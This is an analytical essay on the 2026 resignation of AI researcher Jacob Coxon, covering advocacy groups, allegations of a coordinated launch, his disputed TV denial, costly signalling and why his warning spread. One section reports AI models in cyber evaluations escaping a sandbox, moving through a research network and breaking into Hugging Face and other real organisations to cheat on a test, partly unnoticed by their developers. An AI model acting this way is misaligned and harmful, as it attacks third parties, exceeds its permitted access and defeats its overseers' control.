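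None of these additions came from Coxon, but someone who heard about his warning through Public Citizen could easily think he had alleged a cover-up. If OpenAI then proved it had reported the incident promptly, he might lose credibility over a claim he never made.

Other organisations work on legislation for years and use warnings as they appear. Encode formally sponsored SB 53, meaning it backed the bill early and helped steer it through the legislature. A group like this can tell an insider which committee is considering a bill and which facts would help the bill, but it also has a reason to prefer facts that support the bill.

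### Compiling scattered testimony

Some advocacy organisations collect many warnings and look for a pattern. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a website about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. It combined statements by former staff and executives, corporate documents and press reports that had appeared over several years, including material on the exit agreements. The groups said they had received no funding or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI.

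Almost all of this was already public, but the compilers made it easier to find and compare. A reporter covering OpenAI's restructuring could see in an afternoon that several people who had left at different times had complained about the same executives.

Compiling information about an AI company can expose an organisation to legal demands. AIWI reports that in autumn 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed more than seven non-profits, including Encode and the Midas Project, for information about their funding and any communications with Musk, who was suing the company. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. One non-profit lost its insurance cover, according to AIWI, so even groups that only collect public information may need lawyers.

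AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* applies the same method to unnamed insiders. It describes 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026, including seven about OpenAI and six about xAI. In one, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual material involving children.

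AIWI presents the cases in this total as coming from anonymous insiders, but the one about OpenAI's subpoenas relies largely on named leaders of non-profits, and one about xAI's Pentagon contract came from a former government official. Several of the sources may also have talked to more than one journalist. As with signatures on a joint letter, similar complaints support one another only if the sources learned of the events independently.

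Collections also favour warnings that worked, because people whose warnings achieved nothing are less likely to become case studies. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. It reports that all six of its named whistleblowers brought about some change at their company, but that does not mean a typical employee could expect the same.

### Where the insider's interests diverge

An insider and an advocacy organisation can want the same outcome but disagree about what to say. The organisation needs a message that persuades legislators or donors, while the insider has to defend every sentence, possibly in court, and may want to work in the industry again.

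Accuracy is the most common source of trouble when a campaign takes up an insider's warning. Coxon thought the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI was inadequate for the pressure those companies were under, but, as Stanciuc noted, he did not call it fake. That distinction is inconvenient for a campaign, because "AI companies ignore safety" is a simpler slogan and makes a more direct case for regulation. But an insider who doesn't correct the slogan gives former colleagues a claim they can easily disprove.

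Amplification can take away a whistleblower's privacy, which is hard to recover. The organisations that reposted Coxon's thread all gained from the attention, but it also made him famous overnight, and he had to answer for his past as critics began to investigate him. One used a photograph of him at a machine learning conference in July to argue that he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, not the four he had claimed. Others looked up his scholarship.

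An insider also cannot control which groups promote their warning. AI campaign groups range from ControlAI, which lobbies British politicians, to Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its members had renounced nonviolence, and it warned AI companies about him. If such a group shares a researcher's post, opponents may quote the researcher and the group together.

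Sometimes the organisation is more cautious than the whistleblower. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies. A group that depends on good relations with Anthropic might advise an angry employee to soften a true accusation.

Future plans can also make it harder to separate an insider's interests from an advocacy organisation's. According to Goertzel, Coxon told TIME that the AI Futures Project had inspired him and that he hoped to do work "in that vein". If he joined an advocacy organisation, he would share more of its interests, and listeners could no longer treat his later statements as coming from someone with nothing to gain from the cause.

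Haugen kept more control than most whistleblowers because she had her own lawyers, her own money and documents that others wanted. She could accept a funder's help and still reject its preferred policy in front of the Senate. An AI researcher who can offer only an opinion has much less bargaining power. The researcher would benefit from agreeing in writing beforehand who approves public statements, who pays, and whether the organisation may use the researcher's name in its campaigns.

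## Does coordination make a warning less credible?

Most of Jacob Coxon's critics accuse him of passing off a planned campaign as one man's spontaneous act of conscience. They seldom argue that he made up his fears. Other people plainly helped him publicise his warning. It is less clear whether he misled anyone about their help, and much of that dispute concerns a three-word answer he gave on television.

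### The case that the launch was staged

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge on *All-In* on 12 September, in an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" He pointed to a series of coincidences. A junior employee with almost no followers got an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal, well-connected advocates promoted his thread within minutes, and a team leader at Anthropic endorsed it within two hours. According to L'ADN, Sacks also noted that Daniel Kokotajlo was making similar arguments on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, so the message reached the Journal's conservative readers and Rogan's anti-establishment listeners at once. Elon Musk was suspicious too, saying he did not think a post from a new and nearly inactive account had ever spread like this before.

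Any one of these things could happen by chance, but Sacks thought they were unlikely to all happen together. Four days later, the Washington Examiner was still covering his suggestion that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The coincidence with Rogan's podcast is weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. AI was in the news constantly that month, so almost any date Coxon chose to resign would have coincided with another AI story. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned.

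Goertzel is more interested in Coxon's past than in the launch. He at first accepted the story that Coxon was a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was alarmed. After checking Coxon's background, he decided that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the big companies and then chosen when to go public, with help from a media-savvy network. In 2021, two years before joining OpenAI, Coxon held a fellowship at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. His Good Ventures scholarship followed in 2022. Goertzel doesn't object to Coxon holding these views, but says neither Coxon nor the press presented the story this way.

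This argument is more serious than Sacks's because it affects how much anyone can learn from the warning. An engineer who joins the leading companies with no opinion about AI risk and leaves frightened three years later probably saw something frightening there. If he was already frightened when he arrived, his fear on leaving is much weaker evidence about the companies.

The Journal's profile of Coxon, republished by Hindustan Times, partly supports Goertzel. Coxon read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential book about the dangers of advanced AI, while he was at school. After university he joined London's rationalists, a community that values rigorous reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism. But according to the profile, he worried about superintelligence without doing much about it. He assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if they ever needed to, and his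 time at OpenAI felt to him "like the warm-up to actual crunchtime". While he worked at the companies, he seems to have changed his mind about how close the danger was and whether anyone would step in, and his experience there is some evidence about both.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a longer version of the charge. Its *INVESTIGATION* argues that effective altruists exploited the Hugging Face attack, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. It reports that the non-profits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards gave the letter organisational support, and traces both groups to effective altruist funders or organisations. Encode's general counsel was also among the first people to promote Coxon's thread, so some of the same people clearly worked on both the letter and the publicity for his resignation. That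 does not show that they arranged the resignation. The Hugging Face attack was a security failure at OpenAI, and no advocacy group caused it.

Critics also disagree about who was supposed to benefit. Parker Thayer, quoted in Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), thought the aim was to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Other critics suspect a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Anthropic's investors could profit from such regulations but would lose heavily from the outcome Thayer describes. Two groups might still welcome the same publicity for opposite reasons, but that would not mean they shared a plan.

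### Why a serious warning takes preparation

An employee who plans to accuse her employer publicly should first find out what her contract forbids, have a lawyer read her statement, and decide which journalists to trust. Frances Haugen spent months doing this before she went public, and the preparation did not make her documents less genuine. An unprepared employee is more likely to reveal a real secret by accident or make a claim she cannot support.

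A publicist can help a claim reach more people, but that does not change whether AI companies can control their systems. Several of Coxon's critics accept this. Townhall conceded that its questions did not necessarily disprove his claims. A commentator for The Daily Wire wrote that the launch "was an op — there's no question about it", but still argued that people should take the concerns seriously. Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt.

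Coxon defended his sincerity when the accusations began. His reply, apparently to Musk, became the headline of a post by the blogger Althouse (2026), *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*. One of her readers objected that his sincerity was beside the point, since people in a coordinated campaign may believe every word of it. The reader was right, but the objection also weakens the critics' case, because if sincere people coordinate too, coordination alone is poor evidence of insincerity.

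Some of Coxon's defenders doubt that a campaign could have produced his audience. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no astroturf campaign, meaning a paid campaign disguised as a popular movement, could get 100 million views on X in a day. If one could, the AI industry would have a much better public image. This is a good argument against the idea that publicists manufactured the whole response, but a small, well-timed push could still have helped the thread reach people who were already worried.

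Some people also suspect that talk of extinction is marketing for the AI companies. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that companies that wanted this publicity would not discourage their staff from providing it. He writes that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, keeps current employees, especially at Anthropic, from discussing extinction publicly, and that the most worried people feel they have to resign to talk. One of his examples is Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. But Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported Coxon publicly while still working at Anthropic, so not everyone there has to leave to speak.

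None of these replies addresses honesty, because a person with good reasons to hire a publicist can still be wrong to deny having one.

### What did "Not at all" mean?

Coxon gave his disputed Fox News interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all." *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a sharply critical RedState article, reports the exchange.

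On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon as his warning spread. The site had talked to two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement and obtained an email in which DEY. tried to book him for an interview. RedState dates that email to 9 September. If this is right, the firm was seeking an interview for Coxon the same day he told Baier he had worked with nobody.

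Pirate Wires wrote in a post on X that, according to one source, DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

DEY. has strong links to people who warn about extinction. It represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with Soares's institute, which Yudkowsky founded. But Asianet Newsable also lists Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the movement that worries about AI extinction, as a past client. Other clients include Stanford Medicine and the Gates Foundation. The client list fits a firm that works for many causes, including AI safety.

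The email dates from the day after Coxon posted, so it cannot show that DEY. helped him beforehand. The claim about Soares would be much better evidence, since planning interviews around an announcement requires knowing about it, but the claim comes from a single unnamed source. DEY. could also have heard about the resignation from one of the AI safety people Coxon had consulted, without yet doing any work for him. Coverage of the investigation mentions no contract or fee and does not identify who brought the firm in.

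Coxon gave the Washington Post a narrower denial. In its paraphrase, he "didn't work with any organizations to promote his announcement before posting it on X". He acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post, but said this happened after he posted it. Althouse noticed how much the words "work", "organizations" and "before" limited the denial. Individuals could have helped him beforehand, and organisations could have joined in once the thread was up.

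The Post also wrote that his accusers had "little evidence", which Althouse pointed out is not the same as none. She does not mention DEY., so the Post interview probably came before the Pirate Wires story.

How misleading the answer was depends on what Coxon thought Baier was asking. He may have taken Baier to be asking whether someone had recruited him or planned his resignation. In that case, "Not at all" is consistent with what he later told the Journal, that he decided alone to leave and only then asked friends and AI safety people for advice. He may also have thought "third parties" meant organisations. Someone on live television, a day after suddenly becoming famous, could easily misjudge the scope of a loosely worded question.

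But Baier asked about "coming out" as well as whistleblowing, and most viewers would have taken that to include the publicity. On this reading, Coxon's answer was wrong even without the Pirate Wires story, because he himself has described taking advice and organising a group chat. RedState is right that distinguishing between before and after the post does not make his answer correct, because Baier did not limit the question to what came before.

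Neither Coxon nor DEY. responded to Pirate Wires before it published, and neither appears to have explained the arrangement since. A message showing when the firm began working with him would settle most of the dispute. The evidence so far supports concluding that his answer was at least badly incomplete, but not that anyone scripted his resignation.

An incomplete answer on one subject is a good reason to look harder at other claims that only Coxon can vouch for, such as what unnamed executives told him in private. It matters less for statements that other people have confirmed from their own knowledge. He could have avoided the problem by telling Baier that friends had advised him and that a firm was helping with interviews, which few viewers would have minded.

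### How long was he at Anthropic, and what did he give up?

Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and had presumably kept their shares.

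Others give shorter periods. Sacks said he had been there for about three months, and Goertzel found reports ranging from six weeks to four months. The writer Jordan Schachtel claimed it was less than two months. He based this on the conference photograph, which he dated to 8 July, and pointed to a detail visible on zooming in. Schachtel had apparently made this claim before, corrected it, and then withdrawn the correction.

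Coxon would have started at Anthropic in early May if he served four months, or after 8 July if he served less than two. A photograph is weak evidence for choosing between those dates, even if it showed him with an OpenAI badge, because people often register for conferences months in advance and their details can be out of date when they arrive. Anthropic knows his start date and is not reported to have contradicted him. Four months remains the best-supported figure, though it rests mainly on his own word.

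The date matters most as a check on his honesty. If he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, he would have been more than four months away from receiving any shares, and what he told Axios would be false. The date matters less for judging what he could have learned, because he had done similar work at OpenAI since 2023 and two extra months at Anthropic would not have made him an authority on the company.

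Critics and supporters also interpret Coxon's unvested shares differently. He could expect a valuable grant if he stayed at Anthropic until November, with the company's stock market flotation approaching. Economists would count giving up that prospect as a cost. RedState, however, wrote that he had "no financial skin in the game" because nothing had vested. Nobody has reported how many shares he was due.

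Other facts reduce the cost. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, and someone with valuable shares in one AI company can more easily afford to give up shares in another. He also gained hundreds of thousands of followers within hours, and told TIME he hoped to do public communication about AI. An insincere person might want that fame. But someone who wanted both fame and money had an obvious reason to wait two months, unless the campaign depended on his resigning in September.

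The OpenAI shares could in theory give him another motive, because damage to Anthropic might help its main rival. But his thread was harsher about OpenAI's staff than about Anthropic's, which is hard to reconcile with that motive.

### Illustration: what giving up shares can show

An example with invented numbers shows how a costly signal works. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that a sincere person is four times as likely as an insincere one to forfeit shares. When the listener learns that the speaker has forfeited shares, the odds that the speaker is sincere rise fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is an 80% chance.

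The 80% is the chance that the speaker is sincere, not the chance that the forecast is right. Suppose the listener had given the forecast a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a sincere insider is twice as likely to make such a forecast if it is true as if it is false. Even if the listener were certain that the speaker was sincere, the odds would rise only to 2 to 9, or about 18%. To move the listener much further, the speaker would need evidence about AI rather than about his own character.

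The result depends heavily on the factor of four. If the speaker was already rich, or if fame was likely to make up for the lost shares, an insincere person would find the sacrifice easier, which would lower the factor. A factor of 1.5 would raise the chance of sincerity from 50% to only 60%.

The same method can be used to assess the charge of coordination. If sincere and insincere people are equally likely to use a publicist, the listener should stay at 80% after learning about one. If insincere people are twice as likely to use one, the odds of sincerity halve to 2 to 1, or 67%. A misleading denial probably justifies a larger adjustment than the publicist, because honest people have good reasons to seek help with interviews and fewer reasons to deny it. But some sincere people give bad answers when they feel accused.

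### How audiences react to a speaker's motives

Psychologists have tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students one of four versions of a newspaper interview, in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal was about as persuasive as the official when both argued for more power, but when he argued for less, he persuaded nobody and opinion moved slightly the other way.

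An AI researcher who holds shares in an AI company and asks the industry to slow down is in a similar position to the criminal who wants stronger courts. But the students in Walster and her colleagues' study learned no more about courts from the criminal than from the official, only that the criminal was not arguing for his own benefit. The study measured what persuades people, which can differ from what should persuade them.

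A later experiment helps explain why Coxon's critics care so much about his past. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had students consider a speech against a company that was polluting a river. Some learned that the speaker had a pro-business background, and others that he was a committed environmentalist. The speech was more persuasive when it contradicted what students expected from the speaker's background. By the same logic, "Anthropic engineer fears AI" is a more persuasive story than "effective altruist fears AI", even if both describe the same man with the same reasons.

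Costly acts can persuade people outside the laboratory too. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns in which local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install home solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than those who had not. In follow-up experiments, people took the installation as a sign that the volunteer believed in solar power. Volunteers were not randomly assigned to install panels, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic and better at recruiting anyway, but the follow-up experiments make this less likely to explain the whole difference.

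A message can also be more persuasive when it doesn't seem to be aimed at its audience. Walster and Festinger (1962) had students listen to a conversation between graduate students. Some believed the speakers knew they had an audience, while others thought they were overhearing a private conversation. The apparently overheard conversation was more persuasive, at least when the listeners had a personal stake in the subject. Coxon's thread had much the same appeal, because he offered readers what AI researchers tell each other in private. Evidence of a publicist's involvement spoils the impression of overhearing a private conversation, even if his account is accurate.

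People are bad at noticing hidden sponsorship without help. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 adults a news page containing an article that an advertiser had paid for. Only 17, about 7%, recognised the article as advertising, although it carried a label. Those who recognised it tended to judge it more harshly.

Exposing a hidden sponsor can hurt it more than its original message helped. Michael Pfau and colleagues (2007) studied front groups, organisations whose names hide the companies that fund them. The groups' messages shifted opinion in the companies' favour while the funding stayed hidden. After the researchers revealed who was paying, much of the benefit disappeared and people thought worse of the companies. An insider who accepts help therefore has a practical reason to disclose it early, because critics are likely to find out.

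Campaigns on the AI industry's side have hidden sponsors too. According to Obsolete, a marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The agency's client was Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future, an industry-funded political group. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who received one of the offers, exposed the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. She and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later linked Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", that pretended to be on opposite sides of the debate.

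That campaign paid people to express a view they might not have held. Nobody has produced evidence that DEY. or anyone else paid Coxon to hold his, and he says he was worried about AI, though not very actively, long before he had a publicist. An audience has good reason to resent both kinds of concealment, but only a paid opinion gives it reason to doubt that the speaker believes what he says.

### Illustration: counting endorsements

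Coordination matters most when people treat the number of endorsements as evidence. Suppose a listener gives a claim even odds, and then five people endorse it. Each endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the five reached their views independently, each endorsement doubles the odds, so the odds rise to 32 to 1 and the listener should be about 97% confident.

If all five are repeating one source, the listener has only one piece of evidence, so the odds double once, to 2 to 1, and the listener should be about 67% confident. Most real cases fall between this and five independent warnings. If two of the five know the facts firsthand and the other three are repeating what those two said, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

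Some of Coxon's supporters added evidence, and others did not. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which was evidence Coxon could not have supplied. The advocates who reposted the thread within minutes had no reported inside knowledge of Anthropic in 2026. Kokotajlo knew OpenAI well, but he had left it more than two years earlier. Their reposts showed that they found the warning plausible and wanted others to read it, which was already clear from their careers.

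Even Hubinger and Coxon are only partly independent, because they are colleagues. This matters much more for a forecast of human extinction than for a fact Hubinger could check, such as whether Anthropic has a plan, because two people can reach the same number from a shared argument that may be wrong.

If about ten people in the group chat promoted the thread because Coxon asked them to, their posts brought it more readers but added no new evidence that he was right.

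## How does timing affect how far a warning travels?

AI safety groups were already amplifying warnings when Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma resigned, but neither man's post spread nearly as far as Jacob Coxon's. Lichtenberg concluded that Coxon's timing was right, since more senior people had been giving much the same warning since 2023. The table compares Coxon with the three best-known people who resigned before him.

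| | Hinton, May 2023 | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views on X | No comparable count | 6.1 million, date of count unknown | About 1 million in the first two days | 169 million in five days |
| Recent events | GPT-4 release; open letter calling for a pause | GPT-4o launch | Claude Opus 4.6 release | AI models' attacks on real companies |
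| Public mood on data centres | Not yet a political issue | Little organised opposition | Turning hostile | Clear majority opposed |
| Story given to one outlet first | New York Times interview | None known | None known | Wall Street Journal interview |
| Public support from current colleagues | Thanks, but no reported endorsement | Altman agreed there was "a lot more to do" | None reported | Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks |
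| Pending laws | EU AI Act | California's SB 1047 | Federal whistleblower bill | Proposed superintelligence ban; House AI bills |
| Share sales | Google already public | None announced | $30 billion private funding round | Anthropic flotation planned for October |

The earlier view counts come from Lichtenberg's article, for which Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool, though an editor verified the facts. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) repeats the counts in round numbers but cites the same article, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* gives separate support for Sharma's figure. It cites Forbes for about 1 million views by the afternoon of the day he posted, which suggests his total after two days was higher. Nobody appears to have published an independent count for Leike.

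Such errors are too small to explain the gap. Even if Leike's true total were three times as high, Coxon's would still be about nine times larger. Geoffrey Hinton cannot be ranked because most people heard his warning through newspapers and television.

Users had reposted Coxon's first post 164,000 times by 13 September, about once for every 1,000 views. Sharma's letter had roughly 5,000 reposts, or one for every 200 views. The two rates are not quite comparable, because early readers are often followers and colleagues, who share more readily than strangers do. Still, Sharma's letter seems to have interested the people who saw it, even though it didn't reach many.

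### A recent incident makes a warning concrete

Hinton and Leike warned that AI systems might one day escape human control. By September 2026, Coxon could point to systems that had escaped their developers' tests.

In July, OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such requests, to see the most they could do. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and could install software only through an intermediary server.

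According to OpenAI (2026), the models then found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out of the sandbox. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, they broke into its servers and took answers from its live database.

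Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents performed tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI admitted five days later that the models were its own. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that the developers had not detected the attack. By OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

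The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them connected. In one case Claude published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another, Claude identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Meta also reported a model getting online without permission.

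After these incidents, someone who warned about losing control of AI no longer had to explain how a program could get out of a laboratory. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a test, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercise. But the incidents do support the narrower claim that developers can fail to notice what their models are doing, which matters to Coxon's argument.

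A recent incident does not guarantee that a warning will get attention. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, yet by Lichtenberg's account it drew a weaker political response than Coxon did seven weeks after the disclosure. By then, further revelations had kept the subject in the news. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the week he resigned. If Anthropic did so after he posted his thread on Tuesday evening, the disclosure may have prolonged interest in the thread but cannot have started it.

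### Anger about data centres

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, use a lot of electricity, and many people blame them for higher bills. In several trackers, opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026.

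By September, 64% of respondents in polls Lichtenberg cites rejected the idea that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. At least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved that summer to pause or restrict construction. Lichtenberg is not the only source for this general picture, since the Philadelphia Inquirer's article also describes a growing backlash and calls AI a central issue in November's midterm elections.

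Someone who already resents AI companies has less reason to give them the benefit of the doubt when an employee calls them reckless. Politicians also take less risk by agreeing with the employee if voters are already complaining about the industry. But the polls were about construction and electricity, and a person can oppose a data centre because of its noise and still think talk of extinction is silly.

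Public mood also doesn't explain why Sharma's letter spread so much less than a warning posted the next day. On 10 February Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted a 5,000-word essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". SFist (2026) reports that he compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what Covid-19 would do, and predicted that people would soon lose their jobs to AI. The essay had more than 20 million views within a day and 65 million within two, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a newsletter article that disputed his conclusions.

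Shumer and Sharma wrote for the same platform in the same week. Shumer had not resigned from anything, and no model had yet attacked Hugging Face. But he made a specific prediction about his readers' own lives, while Sharma's readers could not tell what he was predicting. The public was evidently ready for an alarming post about AI by February, and Sharma's letter may have been too vague to benefit from that.

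Coxon's thread also spread in countries where people aren't worried about American data centres. Dalmacija Danas, for example, translated most of it for readers in Croatia in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. Local anger in Texas or Pennsylvania may have helped the thread spread in the United States, but readers abroad must have had other reasons to be interested.

### A planned share offering

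Nolan wrote that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October. An accusation of recklessness matters more to a company that is about to ask the public to invest. A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe the main risks to investors in its prospectus, and analysts and journalists can compare that description with a former researcher's public claims. Financial reporters who might have ignored a junior employee's departure in a quieter year were already looking for news about Anthropic.

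The quiet period before the flotation also limited what Anthropic could safely say. In 2004 the software company Salesforce delayed its flotation after its chief executive cooperated with a New York Times profile. The rules may have slowed Anthropic's reply, but a company can still talk about its ordinary business, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed Coxon on CNN on 13 September.

Sharma's letter also coincided with a large sale of Anthropic's shares. *Anthropic raises $30 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported the completed funding round four days after Sharma posted. The buyers were private investors, who negotiate directly with a company and can ask it their own questions, so a vague public letter was of little use to them. Ordinary savers were not being asked to invest.

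In the week of Coxon's post, Sam Altman told Fortune that listing OpenAI in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. A headline in the Israeli business newspaper Globes (2026) credited a 27-year-old's tweet with postponing a trillion-dollar flotation, though the article left open whether OpenAI had already planned the delay. It probably had, at least in part, since Nolan wrote on the morning after the post that OpenAI's timetable had slipped towards the following year.

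### A deadline gives politicians something to do

A warning is easier for politicians to act on if they already have a decision to make. In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to California's leaders to criticise OpenAI for opposing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The legislature was days from its final vote, and the letter only had to reach the few people who would decide whether the bill became law. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

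Coxon had no such vote to influence. The closest equivalent was the midterm election eight weeks away, which gave candidates a reason to talk about AI but did not require them to pass a law. Senator Bernie Sanders could respond quickly because he had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", a comment that did not commit him to any action. An approaching election therefore probably increases how many politicians comment on a warning more than how many act on it.

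### Can repetition make a danger seem real?

The explanations so far assume that people listened to Coxon because they had better reasons to take him seriously. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how concern about a danger can grow without better reasons. Psychologists had already found that people judge an event more likely if they can easily think of examples. Kuran and Sunstein argued that this can create a cycle. News about a danger leads people to discuss it, which makes it easier to recall and so seem more likely, and this leads to more discussion and more news.

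They thought the process keeps going because people who know little about a subject treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and because people go along with a popular fear to avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. A legislator who knows nothing about alignment might believe Coxon because so many others seem to. A more sceptical one might stay quiet to avoid looking careless about the end of the world.

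One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that developers had built around a chemical dump. Public fear in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped produce a federal clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to residents' health was much weaker than the reaction implied. They also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists who try to start such cascades. The advocates who reposted Coxon's thread within minutes would fit that description, even if they were sincere.

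Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students to judge the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students became more confident in statements that appeared every time, including the false ones, but not in statements they were seeing for the first time. Hearing several times in a week that AI could kill everyone may have a similar effect, even if every report goes back to the same thread.

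Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. A doctor who warned of a real epidemic could set off a cascade. Finding that a cascade built Coxon's audience would therefore not count against his forecast, though the size of that audience is not evidence for it.

paddo thinks something different happened. He borrows the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's term "preference cascade", for a process in which people reveal beliefs they already held once they see that others share them. On this account Coxon did not persuade his colleagues of anything. He made it easier for them to say in public what they were already saying in private. This fits Hubinger and Marks well, since both had signed the July letter. It may not fit the public, many of whom had probably never thought about the question. Comparable polls on extinction from just before and just after the thread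 would help to show whether people changed their minds or only started talking.

paddo also argues that the colleagues' support caused most of the thread's reach, because AI companies had met earlier resignations with silence. That is a little too strong, as Altman had partly agreed with Leike, though in much milder terms than Hubinger's. Hubinger posted 83 minutes after Coxon, early enough to have influenced most of the first day's views. But he may have decided to post because the thread was already spreading. X could settle this by publishing hourly counts.

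### How much of it was luck?

Researchers have tested how much chance affects popularity by running the same event several times, which nobody can do with a resignation. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) invited more than 14,000 people to a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some people chose without knowing what anyone else had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song.

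When people could see download counts, the hits became bigger, but different groups produced different hits. Songs that people liked when choosing independently seldom did badly, and those they disliked seldom did well. Most of the others could finish almost anywhere, depending on which happened to get early downloads.

A very small early advantage can be enough to change how a post is received. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly selected comments on a news website one artificial upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. A repost from a well-known account in the first ten minutes might give a resignation thread a similar boost, with a much larger audience.

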